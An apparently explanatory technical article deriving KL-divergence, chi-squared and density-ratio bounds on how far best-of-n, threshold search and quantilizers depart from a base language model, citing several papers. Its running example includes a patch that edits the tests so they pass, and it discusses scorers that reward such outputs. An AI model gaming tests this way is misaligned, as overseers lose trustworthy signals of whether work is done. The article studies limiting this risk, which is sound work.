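# KL-divergence and quantile bounds on how far search departs from a base language model

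## What it means for search to depart from a base model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt and generates text by sampling from that distribution. Many systems add a search step that samples several candidates, scores each with a second program, and returns one that scored well. This makes high-scoring outputs more common and low-scoring outputs less common, so the system's outputs follow a different distribution from the model's. The size of that difference matters for safety because developers who have tested a model on its own want to know how much of what they learned still holds once they add search.

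A base model, which papers usually call the reference policy, generates candidates, and a scorer gives each one a score. The scorer may be a reward model (a network trained on human judgements to predict which responses people prefer), a value estimate of how well an unfinished answer will turn out, or a verifier such as a proof checker or a suite of unit tests. A selection rule then picks the output. The simplest rule, best-of-n, draws n independent candidates and returns the one with the highest score, while a tree search selects repeatedly as the text grows. The searched policy is the distribution of final outputs that sampling and selection together produce.

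*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) formalises this arrangement as a "sample-and-evaluate" framework. For a given prompt, an algorithm may draw N responses from the base model and learn each response's score and its probability under the base model. It has no other access to the base model or the scorer, and N measures the computation it uses. The framework covers best-of-n and schemes that accept or reject candidates one at a time. All of these methods return a response that was originally sampled from the base model.

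### Two claims about confinement

That last fact suggests that picking among a language model's samples is safer than searching over all possible strings. A search over all strings might find something no person or model would ever write, just because it scored well. A search limited to the model's samples seems safer because it returns things the model would have produced anyway. This argument combines two claims of very different strengths.

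The support claim is that search returns only what the base model can sample. This is true of pure selection, but it rules out almost nothing. A language model computes probabilities with a function called the softmax, which gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability above zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite text the generation rules permit therefore has positive probability too, although many correct answers are "effectively invisible under finite sampling". For example, a text of 100 tokens, each given a probability of one in ten billion, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. It is within the model's support, but no realistic amount of sampling will produce it. The support also includes any working computer virus or proof of an open conjecture that fits the length limit.

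Many systems truncate the distribution by discarding the least likely tokens at each step. The support claim then rules out some texts, because search cannot reach the discarded tokens. But the remaining set is still very large. Two permitted tokens at each of 100 positions give about 10³⁰ texts. Here "base model" means the distribution the system samples from, including its temperature and any truncation.

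Sampling cannot show that an output lies outside the base model's support. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a question in all of 8,192 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is still about 3.7 in 10,000.

For this reason, researchers who study training often replace exact support with a practical version of it. Wu and colleagues define a model's empirical support as the set of questions on which it produces at least one verified success within a fixed number of samples. They apply the idea to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which adjusts a model's weights to make outputs that pass an automatic check more likely. *SAGE* (2026) states a strong form of the confinement claim for such training: any correct completion to which the trained model gives non-negligible probability must already lie in the reference model's empirical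 support. However, one trained model that Wu and colleagues tested solved 48 questions on which its base model had no success at budgets of 1,024 samples or more, and it failed on 175 that the base model could solve. The 48 gains do not refute the theorem, because a small positive success rate can produce zero successes in a few thousand draws. They do show that the claim depends heavily on what rate counts as "non-negligible".

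The rate claim, that outputs which are rare under the base model stay rare after selection, is the useful one. Suppose some harmful kind of output has a probability of one in a million under the base model alone. An operator wants to know whether search leaves it near one in a million or raises it to one in a thousand, but the support claim is true in both cases. Training, for example, can greatly change the rates of answers that the base model could already produce. On a hard graph-colouring task, Wu and colleagues found that the base model answered 12% of questions correctly in one attempt and the trained model 96%. With 2,048 attempts per question, both reached 100%.

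The rate claim is false without a number attached, because people run searches to make some rare outputs common. Wu and colleagues derive the extreme case for a checker that marks each output correct or incorrect. If a fraction c of the base model's outputs is correct, taking reweighting by the checker to its limit leaves only correct outputs, each 1/c times as likely as before. A model that is correct once in a thousand draws becomes correct every time, and each correct output becomes a thousand times as likely. If the checker mistakes a harmful output for a correct one, that output gains the same factor of a thousand. An operator therefore needs to know how many times more likely a given search can make an output, and the bounds address that question.

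### Density ratio, KL divergence and chi-squared divergence

For a fixed prompt, let p₀(y) and p(y) be the probabilities of an output y under the base model and the searched policy, respectively. The density ratio at y is p(y)/p₀(y). A ratio of 1 means search has not changed the output's probability, and a ratio of 10 means search has made the output ten times as likely. The support claim is that the ratio is finite at every output, and the rate claim is that it is small.

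To illustrate the measures, suppose a prompt asks for a repair to a faulty program and the base model can produce only three patches. Patch A fixes part of the fault, patch B fixes all of it, and patch C leaves the fault in place but edits the tests so that they pass. The base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a search changes these to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Output | Base model | Searched policy | Density ratio | Log of ratio | Term in KL | Term in chi-squared |
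|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: partial fix | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.667 | −0.405 | −0.243 | 0.10 |
| B: full fix | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.333 | 1.204 | 0.361 | 0.49 |
| C: edited tests | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 2.303 | 0.230 | 0.81 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.348 | 1.40 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of the log of the density ratio over the searched policy's outputs:

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(y) · ln[p(y)/p₀(y)]

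In the example, the KL divergence is 0.348 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so this search has moved the distribution by roughly half a bit. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so averaging the opposite log ratio over the base model's outputs gives a different value, 0.234 nats. Researchers who tune language models track KL divergence closely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small value is desirable because it implies the tuned model largely keeps the reference model's capabilities.

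The chi-squared divergence squares the differences before it adds them up:

χ²(p, p₀) = Σ [p(y) − p₀(y)]² / p₀(y)

Squaring gives more weight to large ratios. Patch C supplies 0.81 of the total of 1.40, although its term in the KL divergence is smaller than patch B's. Adding 1 to the chi-squared divergence gives the mean density ratio over the searched policy's outputs, here 2.4. Huang and colleagues call this mean "coverage" and use it to measure how well a base model covers the outputs of a better policy that an algorithm is trying to match.

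Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, treats KL divergence and chi-squared divergence as f-divergences, each of which averages a function of the density ratio over the base model's outputs. For a ratio x, the function is x ln x for KL divergence and (x − 1)² for chi-squared.

A density-ratio cap is a number K that the ratio does not exceed at any output, so it involves no averaging. The smallest cap in the example is 10. The log of the smallest cap is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) interprets as the worst-case counterpart of KL divergence. The same quantity defines differential privacy, a standard that limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data.

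van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the three measures always fall in one order:

KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ ln K

For the patches, the inequality is 0.348 ≤ 0.875 ≤ 2.303. When the three quantities are finite, they are equal only if the searched policy is the base model's distribution restricted to some set of outputs. A cap therefore limits the KL divergence, which can be small even when the cap is large.

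A search's average departure from the base model can be small even when its worst-case departure is large. If patch C stays at 0.10 and A and B return to their original proportions, at about 0.818 and 0.082, the KL divergence drops from 0.348 to 0.144 nats. By that measure the search is now much closer to the base model, but patch C is still ten times as likely as under the base model. The gap grows for rarer outputs. If a search raises an output's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the density ratio is 1,000, but the output's own term in the KL divergence is only about 0.007 nats.

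With a cap in hand, the rate claim takes one line to prove. For any set E of outputs, with P₀(E) and P(E) as its total probability before and after search,

P(E) = Σ [p(y)/p₀(y)] · p₀(y) ≤ K · Σ p₀(y) = K · P₀(E),

where both sums run over the outputs in E. A cap of K multiplies the probability of any event by at most K. If K is 10, an event with a base rate of one in a million happens at most once in 100,000 outputs after search.

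The inequality holds for every event, so we don't need to list the harmful outputs beforehand or even be able to recognise them. van Erven and Harremoës also show that it is as tight as possible, in that the largest ratio over events equals the largest ratio over single outputs. But it is only useful when the base rate is low. With K at 1,000 and a base rate of one in 500, the upper bound is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

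A real model has far more than three possible outputs, and each row of a table like the one above would stand for thousands of different patches. Grouping outputs into classes can lower a divergence but never raise it, by the data processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës prove for all Rényi divergences. A KL divergence or a cap computed from a few broad categories may therefore understate how far search has moved the distribution over full texts.

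### Score, true utility, error and cost

Density ratios measure how much probability has moved, but whether the move did any harm depends on what the scorer was measuring. True utility is how well an output does what the designers want, and the score is an estimate of it. (Some papers call these the true or "golden" reward and the proxy reward.) The error is the score minus the true utility. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, start from the observation that a reward learned from data always has some error.

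Suppose the scorer gives patches A, B and C scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and their true utilities are 0.5, 0.9 and 0, so the scorer is wrong only about C. Moving from the base model to the searched policy raises the average score from 0.541 to 0.670, but raises the average utility only from 0.531 to 0.570. About 70% of the gain in average score is error, because the average error grows from 0.01 to 0.10.

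Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's quality by its expected squared error over responses drawn from the base model, which matches the common practice of fitting reward models to such responses. The patch scorer's expected squared error is 0.01 over the base model's responses but 0.10 over the outputs that the search returns. Testing the scorer only on the base model's responses would therefore underestimate its error after search by a factor of ten, which is the density ratio at patch C.

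Cost is a non-negative measure of harm that the score may not reflect, and it can have its own unit. If patch C has a cost of 40 hours of an engineer's time tracing a hidden fault, and A and B have zero cost, the expected cost is 0.4 hours under the base model and 4 hours after search. Because cost is never negative, a good output cannot cancel the harm of a bad one in the average. The guarantee for quantilizers (rules that sample at random from the base model's top-scoring fraction) relies on this. Error can be negative, since a scorer can underrate an output as well as overrate it. Error and cost can also occur separately. A scorer that overrates a dull but harmless answer makes an error with zero cost, and a scorer that ranks answers correctly for helpfulness may have no term for the private data that one of them leaks.

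## Best-of-n sampling and its KL formula

The base model's probabilities and the scorer's ranking of the outputs exactly determine the output distribution of best-of-n. We can use that distribution to derive a formula for its KL divergence from the base model and an upper bound on its density ratio to the base model.

### The output distribution

Suppose that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores at most as high as y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner of n independent draws scores at most as high as y only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. The winner scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. Subtracting leaves the probability that the winner is y itself:

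p(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Beirami and colleagues prove this with a construction that also makes the later results easier to see. They place the outputs end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, in order of increasing score, and give each output a segment whose length is its base probability. Sampling from the base model is then the same as picking a uniformly random point and returning the output whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n such points and returns the output whose segment contains the rightmost one.

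In the earlier example of three patches, A (the partial fix) covers 0 to 0.90, B (the full fix) covers 0.90 to 0.99, and C (the edited tests) covers 0.99 to 1. With n = 4, best-of-n returns A with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, B with probability 0.99⁴ − 0.9⁴ = 0.304, and C with probability 1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.039. The density ratios are 0.73, 3.38 and 3.94.

Only the order of the scores 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 matters in this calculation. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), who introduced *BOND*, a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n, point out that any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ranking unchanged. If patch C scored 1,000 instead of 1.0, the searched policy would be the same.

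### From the distribution to the formula

A language model usually spreads its probability over so many long texts that each one covers a minute stretch of the interval. It is then convenient to treat the outputs as continuous and to describe each by its score quantile u, the fraction of the base model's draws that score lower. The winner's quantile is at most u with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density ratio at quantile u:

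p/p₀ = n · uⁿ⁻¹

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the same density for a continuous base model and a score that is different for every response. With n = 4, a response at the top becomes four times as likely and a median response half as likely. The ratio equals 1 at u = 0.63, so every response below the 63rd percentile becomes less likely.

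The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio over the searched policy:

KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln u du

Integration by parts gives −1/n for the last integral, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The first term, ln n, is the log ratio at the top of the ranking. The winner usually ranks slightly below the top, and the second term is the average resulting drop in the log ratio, which is always less than one nat.

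| n | ln n | (n − 1)/n | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.750 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.773 | 0.938 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.159 | 0.984 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 0.999 | 5.91 |

For large n, each doubling of the number of candidates adds about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence, and a million candidates bring it to only 12.8 nats. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions against reading too much into this slow growth. A fixed sampling budget bounds the divergence, but the bound rises without limit if an operator keeps raising the budget.

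### From equality to upper bound

For several years researchers treated this formula as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) list six papers that did so, beginning with Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and including Hilton and Gao's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022). These papers used the formula to plot how much reward or win rate each method gains for a given departure from the base model. Beirami and colleagues disproved the equality and showed that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence.

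Their counterexample has two outputs, each with a base probability of one half, and a scorer that prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The true divergence is

KL = ln 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ),

where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities x and 1 − x. At n = 4 the true value is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 1,000 the true value is still only 0.69, or ln 2, while the formula gives 5.91. Once the search returns the better output almost every time, further candidates change nothing, but the formula keeps growing.

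The formula never underestimates the true KL divergence. It measures how far the distribution of the winning point's position is from uniform, but a reader of the output sees only which stretch the point fell in. The winning point tends to lie towards the right end of its stretch, and the formula counts this tendency even though it makes no difference to the text. Beirami and colleagues show that each output adds an excess equal to its winning probability times the KL divergence between the distribution of the winning point's position within that stretch and a uniform distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, so the total excess isn't either. The true KL divergence is therefore at most ln n − (n − 1)/n for every n and every prompt.

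For the three patches, the formula is far above the true divergence at a small n, because patch A covers nine tenths of the interval. At n = 4 the true divergence is 0.22 nats, about a third of the formula's value.

Because this error overstates the KL divergence, the formula still gives an upper bound on the departure from the base model. Beirami and colleagues note that earlier papers overstated how far best-of-n had moved, so its real trade-off between reward and KL divergence is at least as good as those papers reported. However, the formula can be a very inaccurate estimate of the actual divergence.

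### The size of the gap

The gap between the formula and the true divergence depends on how often the base model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues prove that

gap ≤ 2n(n − 1) · Σ p₀(y)²

The sum is the probability that two independent draws from the base model are identical. Since n candidates form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the candidates. If no text has a base probability above one in a million, the sum is also at most one in a million, and the gap at n = 64 is at most 0.008 nats. Beirami and colleagues observe that this condition is implicit in Hilton and Gao's derivation.

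The bound is often much larger than the actual gap. With 100 equally likely outputs and n = 10, it allows a gap of 1.8 nats, which is more than the formula's value of 1.40, but the actual gap is about 0.0004. Beirami and colleagues draw a better rough rule from their results, based on the product of n and the base probability of the winning output. The formula is nearly exact when this product is far below 1, but the gap can be large when it is far above 1. If the top-scoring output has a fixed base probability ε, the gap eventually grows like ln(nε), without limit. In their calculations for uniform distributions over 10 to 10,000 outputs, the true KL divergence levelled off once n was about as large as the number of outputs.

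The lower bound on the gap comes from counting the excess of the top-scoring output alone. Subtracting that excess from the formula gives a sharper upper bound on the KL divergence:

dₙ(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · ln{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε}

The first term is the part of the formula's integral that lies below the top output's stretch, and the second is the top output's exact contribution. An operator rarely knows ε, because the top-scoring output may never have appeared, so Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the base probability of the actual winner instead. With n = 16, a winner with a base probability of one half gives an estimate of 0.69 nats, and a winner with a base probability of one in a billion gives 1.84, the same as the formula. The estimate never exceeds the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved,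 that its average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests are consistent with this.

They also tried the estimator on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model. They chose four prompts from a public set of instructions: turn a sentence about rain into a yes/no question, describe the function of a motherboard, name the capital of France, and give three tips for staying healthy. They scored each response by its log-likelihood under the model. On the two prompts with few plausible answers, including the one about France, the formula was loose even at n of about 20, while the estimator gave much lower values, close to the sharper bound. The results were similar when they scored responses by brevity instead.

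Beirami and colleagues describe these four prompts as cherry-picked. Scoring by likelihood also favours responses with a high base probability, which is the condition for a large gap. The experiment shows that the formula can be misleading for short factual questions. For long open-ended answers, where the same text rarely appears twice, their theorem implies the formula is close to exact.

Another of their constructed examples shows how the KL divergence can stay low while a rare output becomes much more likely. There are five outputs. The one with the highest score has a base probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, the KL divergence is only 1.41 nats, and most of that comes from choosing the best of the four common outputs. Yet the rare output is 99.5 times as likely as under the base model. As n passes 10,000, the search begins to select it regularly,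 and the divergence climbs towards 9.2 nats. An operator who estimates the divergence from a few runs at n = 100 would probably not see the rare output, since it is selected in only about one run in a hundred.

### Mroueh's proof and the other divergences

Beirami and colleagues assume that the set of outputs is finite and that no two outputs have the same score, and they call these assumptions fairly unrestrictive. Mroueh disagrees about the second, saying that practical reward models usually violate it. Verifiers violate it too, since a suite of unit tests may give the same pass mark to thousands of different programs. Mroueh's proof allows for tied scores and infinite sets of outputs.

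He starts from a standard exponential random variable E, whose density at x is e⁻ˣ. For any distribution of scores, there is a non-decreasing function T such that T(E) has that distribution. Because T preserves order, the highest of n scores has the same distribution as T applied to the largest of n independent copies of E. This is Rényi's representation of order statistics, which are values identified by their rank in a sample.

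By the data processing inequality, applying T can't increase a divergence, so the KL divergence between the winning score and an ordinary score is at most the divergence between the largest of n exponentials and a single one. Mroueh computes this bound by substituting u = 1 − e⁻ˣ, which turns it into the integral above and gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step is to go from scores back to texts. Mroueh assumes that one random procedure can turn a score into a text with the correct distribution, both for the base model and for best-of-n. This holds if best-of-n breaks ties at random, because texts with equal scores then keep the same relative probabilities as under the base model. A second use of the data processing inequality completes the proof.

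The same steps show when the formula is exact. Mroueh requires a different score for every output, an infinite set of outputs, and a cumulative distribution of scores that is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so for n above 1 the formula always overstates the KL divergence at least slightly. Ties increase the overstatement. With random tie-breaking, all outputs that share a score act like a single output with their combined probability. If a pass/fail checker accepts one draw in a thousand, the true KL divergence at n = 1,000 is 3.71 nats, while the formula gives 5.91, however many different texts pass.

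Mroueh's argument works for any divergence that obeys the data processing inequality. For an f-divergence, the bound is the integral of f(n uⁿ⁻¹) over u from 0 to 1. His results follow, with values for three choices of n.

| Measure | Upper bound | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 0.64 | 3.17 | 5.91 |
| KL divergence, reversed | n − 1 − ln n | 1.61 | 58.8 | 992 |
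| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 1.29 | 31.3 | 499 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Hellinger | 2(1 − √n)²/(n + 1) | 0.40 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| Rényi, order α | [α ln n − ln(α(n − 1) + 1)]/(α − 1) | 0.83 (α = 2) | 3.47 (α = 2) | 6.22 (α = 2) |

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, so it can't exceed 1. At n = 64 it may be 0.92, so the searched policy and the base model can be almost entirely different distributions even though the KL divergence is only 3.17 nats. The reversed KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to n because selection nearly eliminates the low-ranked outputs that the base model often produces.

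The chi-squared bound also grows roughly in proportion to n. It limits the mean density ratio (chi-squared plus 1) to n²/(2n − 1), slightly more than n/2. In the continuous case, the density ratio of the returned output is spread almost evenly between 0 and n. At n = 1,000, about half of all returned outputs are therefore at least 500 times as likely as under the base model, which is not obvious from the KL divergence of 5.91 nats.

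### Why the density ratio never exceeds n

As the order α of the Rényi divergence goes to infinity, Mroueh's bound tends to ln n, which is the log of a density-ratio cap of n. There is a much shorter proof of that cap. Best-of-n can return y only if at least one of the n candidates is y. Each candidate is y with probability p₀(y), and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

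p(y) ≤ n · p₀(y)

The argument doesn't assume anything about the scorer, so the cap holds whether the reward model is accurate or seriously flawed. It holds even if an adversary reads all n candidates and returns the most harmful, because the adversary can still pick only from what the base model produced. The cap requires each candidate to follow the base model's distribution for the prompt and the operator to fix n in advance, but it doesn't require the candidates to be independent.

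With independent candidates, the same reasoning gives a slightly sharper result for any set E of outputs. The winner can be in E only if some candidate is, so

P(E) ≤ 1 − (1 − P₀(E))ⁿ ≤ n · P₀(E)

The first inequality is an equality when the scorer ranks everything in E above everything else. In that case, a harmful kind of output with a base rate of one in a million reaches a rate of about one in a thousand at n = 1,000, and no scorer can push it higher. For a base rate of one in 500 at the same n, the cap alone gives a useless limit of 2, while the sharper bound gives 0.86, which is still high. The cap also limits expected cost to n times its value under the base model, by the same reasoning as the guarantee for quantilizers.

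Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, derive the exact ratio when the search breaks ties at random:

p(y)/p₀(y) = [F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ]/[F(y) − F⁻(y)] = Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side has n terms, each between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed n. It is close to n only when F and F⁻ are both close to 1, which happens when an output scores strictly higher than almost all samples from the base model.

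Sessa and colleagues derive the same limit by writing the ratio as a product of two factors. One factor, Fⁿ⁻¹, penalises outputs that score poorly. The other corrects for the chance that the base model draws the same output more than once, and always lies between 1 and n. For patch A at n = 4, the penalty is 0.73 and the correction is 1, because A has the lowest score and is selected only if all four draws produce it. For patch C, there is no penalty and the correction is 3.94.

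The ratio increases with the score, so the smallest valid cap is the ratio at the top score. If the base model reaches that score with probability ε, the cap is [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε, which is never more than n or 1/ε. At n = 1,000, the search returns patch C almost every time, so patch C is only 100 times as likely as under the base model. With the checker that accepts one draw in a thousand, each accepted output becomes 632 times as likely at n = 1,000 and at most 1,000 times as likely for any n. For long texts and a finely graded score, ε is usually so small that the smallest cap is practically n.

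An operator can estimate the ratio for a particular response without knowing any text's probability, which is useful because many commercial interfaces return only samples. Schweisthal and colleagues draw a pool of extra responses to the same prompt and count how many score below that response. If there are no ties, their estimate is n times the fraction of all groups of n − 1 responses from the pool in which every member scores lower. For example, at n = 4, if a response beats eight of nine others, it beats every member of 56 of the 84 possible groups of three, so its estimated ratio is 4 × 56/84, or about 2.7. The estimate is correct on average for any pool of at least n − 1 responses, and like the true ratio it always lies between 0 and n.

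The cap is relative to the model that supplies the candidates, which may itself be the product of earlier selection. Sessa and colleagues note that applying best-of-n twice is equivalent to running best-of-n² on the original model, since (Fⁿ)ⁿ is F raised to the power n². Their training method therefore imitates best-of-n repeatedly with a small n. If each round were exact, a single draw from the model after ten rounds with n = 2 would match best-of-1,024 from the original. Running best-of-64 on the trained model would then have a cap of 64 relative to that model but 65,536 relative to the original, so base rates measured before training would be much less informative about the final outputs.

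## Quantilizers and the limit on expected cost

Best-of-n caps the density ratio as a by-product of how it samples. Jessica Taylor designed a selection rule, the quantilizer, around such a cap. She presented it at a 2016 workshop while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. She was concerned about programs that pick whichever action has the highest expected score when the score leaves out some of what their operators care about. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a program designed to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If a crash is the most profitable outcome, the program will try to cause one.

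A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a score and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the outputs by score, keeps the highest-ranking ones that together hold a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from those in proportion to their base probabilities. An output inside the top fraction therefore has probability

p(y) = p₀(y)/q,

and an output below it has probability zero. An output that straddles the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than p₀(y)/q. If we lay the outputs end to end from 0 to 1 in order of score, as before, a quantilizer picks a uniformly random point in the rightmost stretch of length q. With q = 1 it is just the base model. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes to return only the best-scoring output that the base model can produce.

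MIRI presents the rule as a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. A plain satisficer may therefore take an action that no person would take, such as building a second program that maximises the score. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if the action is rare enough in the base distribution, and Taylor's cost theorem makes this precise.

### The cost theorem

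Let c(y) be any non-negative cost, and let E₀[c] be its average over the base model's outputs. A quantilizer's expected cost is

E[c] = Σ p(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ [p₀(y)/q] · c(y) = E₀[c]/q

The inequality holds because no output has a density ratio above 1/q. The cost must also be non-negative, since replacing p(y) with something larger could lower the sum if c(y) were negative. MIRI gives the bound for two values of q. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times.

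On average, one in ten draws from the base model lands in the top tenth of the ranking, and these draws follow the same distribution as the outputs of a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The base model's expected cost is therefore a tenth of the quantilizer's expected cost, plus the contribution from the other nine tenths of outputs.

In the three-patch example, patch C (the edited tests) has a cost of 40 hours and the other two patches have none. The base model's expected cost is 0.4 hours.

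| q | A: partial fix | B: full fix | C: edited tests | Expected cost (hours) | Limit, 0.4/q (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 400 |

The expected cost equals its limit as long as the top fraction contains all the costly outputs. Here that is true down to q = 0.01, where the rule returns only patch C and further selection can't raise the expected cost.

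The theorem holds for every non-negative cost function, so the operator doesn't have to write the cost down. The operator only needs to know that the base model's average cost is low.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that no rule with the same protection achieves a higher average score. The proof begins by turning the protection into a cap. Suppose a policy p satisfies E[c] ≤ E₀[c]/q for every non-negative cost. Choose the cost that is 1 at a single output y* and 0 everywhere else. Its expected value is p(y*) under the policy and p₀(y*) under the base model, so the inequality becomes

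p(y*) ≤ p₀(y*)/q

Since y* can be any output, the policy's density ratio is at most 1/q everywhere. The proof of the cost theorem already establishes the converse, because the only property of quantilizers it uses is this cap. The guarantee therefore holds for all costs exactly when the density ratio is capped at 1/q.

What remains is to find the highest average score that the cap allows. Write p_q for the quantilizer, s(y) for the score, and t for the score at the boundary of the top fraction. For any other policy p that respects the cap,

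Σ [p_q(y) − p(y)] · [s(y) − t] ≥ 0

No term in this sum is negative. For outputs that score above t, the quantilizer's probability is at the cap, so p can't exceed it and both brackets are zero or positive. For outputs that score below t, the quantilizer's probability is zero, so neither bracket is positive and their product can't be negative. For outputs that score exactly t, the second bracket is zero. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the terms containing t cancel, which leaves Σ p_q(y)s(y) ≥ Σ p(y)s(y). Therefore, no policy under the same cap on the density ratio has a higher expected score than the quantilizer, which puts all its probability on the top fraction q.

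Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates and proves these theorems, and notes that they are an argument against some more familiar methods. Those methods return the single output with the highest weighted sum of score and likelihood under the base distribution. A rule that always returns the same output y has a density ratio of 1/p₀(y) at y. For a long text with a base probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, the ratio is 10³⁰⁰, however heavily the rule weights likelihood. A quantilizer keeps its ratio low by sampling at random from a large set.

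### How much selection to use

Carey turns the cost theorem into a guarantee about true utility. Suppose utility equals the score minus a hidden cost, and the hidden cost averages at most k under the base model. A quantilizer's expected utility is then at least

E[s] − k/q,

where E[s] is its average score. No other policy has a better worst case than the best quantilizer. If a policy's largest density ratio is K, an adversary can load the whole hidden cost onto the output with that ratio and make the expected cost kK. Among all policies with the same K, the quantilizer with q = 1/K has the highest average score.

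The formula can also be used to choose how hard to select. Suppose scores under the base model are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and k is 0.5. The average score of the top fraction q is 100 − 50q, so the guaranteed utility is 100 − 50q − 0.5/q. This is 49.5 for the base model alone, rises to 90 at q = 0.1, falls back to 49.5 at q = 0.01 and reaches about −400 at q = 0.001. The best choice is q = √(k/50), or 0.1. If k were a hundred times smaller, the best q would be only ten times smaller, or 0.01. With no hidden cost, the guaranteed utility would keep rising as q shrank. If every output had nearly the same score, the operator should use the base model unchanged, because selection would gain almost nothing and could still multiply the cost.

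An operator usually has only a rough idea of k, which makes this a guide to the trade-off more than a recipe.

### Threshold search is a quantilizer

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build. That is reasonable for an agent acting in the world, because nobody can write down how likely a sensible person is to take each action. But a language model already provides a base distribution to sample from, so a very simple program can implement a quantilizer.

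The program draws samples until one reaches a set score, and returns it. Beirami and colleagues call this "rewind-and-repeat"; here it is threshold search. Let q be the chance that a single sample passes. The search returns a passing output y if it draws y first, or fails once and then draws y, or fails twice and then draws y, and so on, so

p(y) = p₀(y) · [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = p₀(y)/q

This is exactly the quantilizer's distribution. A system that writes programs until one passes its unit tests is a threshold search, with q equal to the pass rate. A threshold can't produce every value of q when outputs have equal scores. For the three patches, q can only be 1, 0.10 or 0.01. To get a q of 0.25, the search would have to accept patch A at random some of the time.

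The number of draws averages 1/q, which is also the density-ratio cap. Every output that the search can return has a density ratio of exactly 1/q, so the average log ratio is the log of the cap:

KL = ln(1/q)

This is the special case in which KL divergence, the log of 1 + χ² and the log of the cap all coincide.

Operators rarely know q, but they can count draws. If the search accepts the Mth sample, Beirami and colleagues estimate the KL divergence as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1). This estimate is correct on average because the search makes at least j failed draws with probability (1 − q)ʲ, and the sum of (1 − q)ʲ/j over all j ≥ 1 is ln(1/q), the KL divergence. The estimate is 2.08 nats if the search accepts its fifth sample and zero if it accepts its first. The mean of M over many runs on the same prompt estimates the cap, 1/q.

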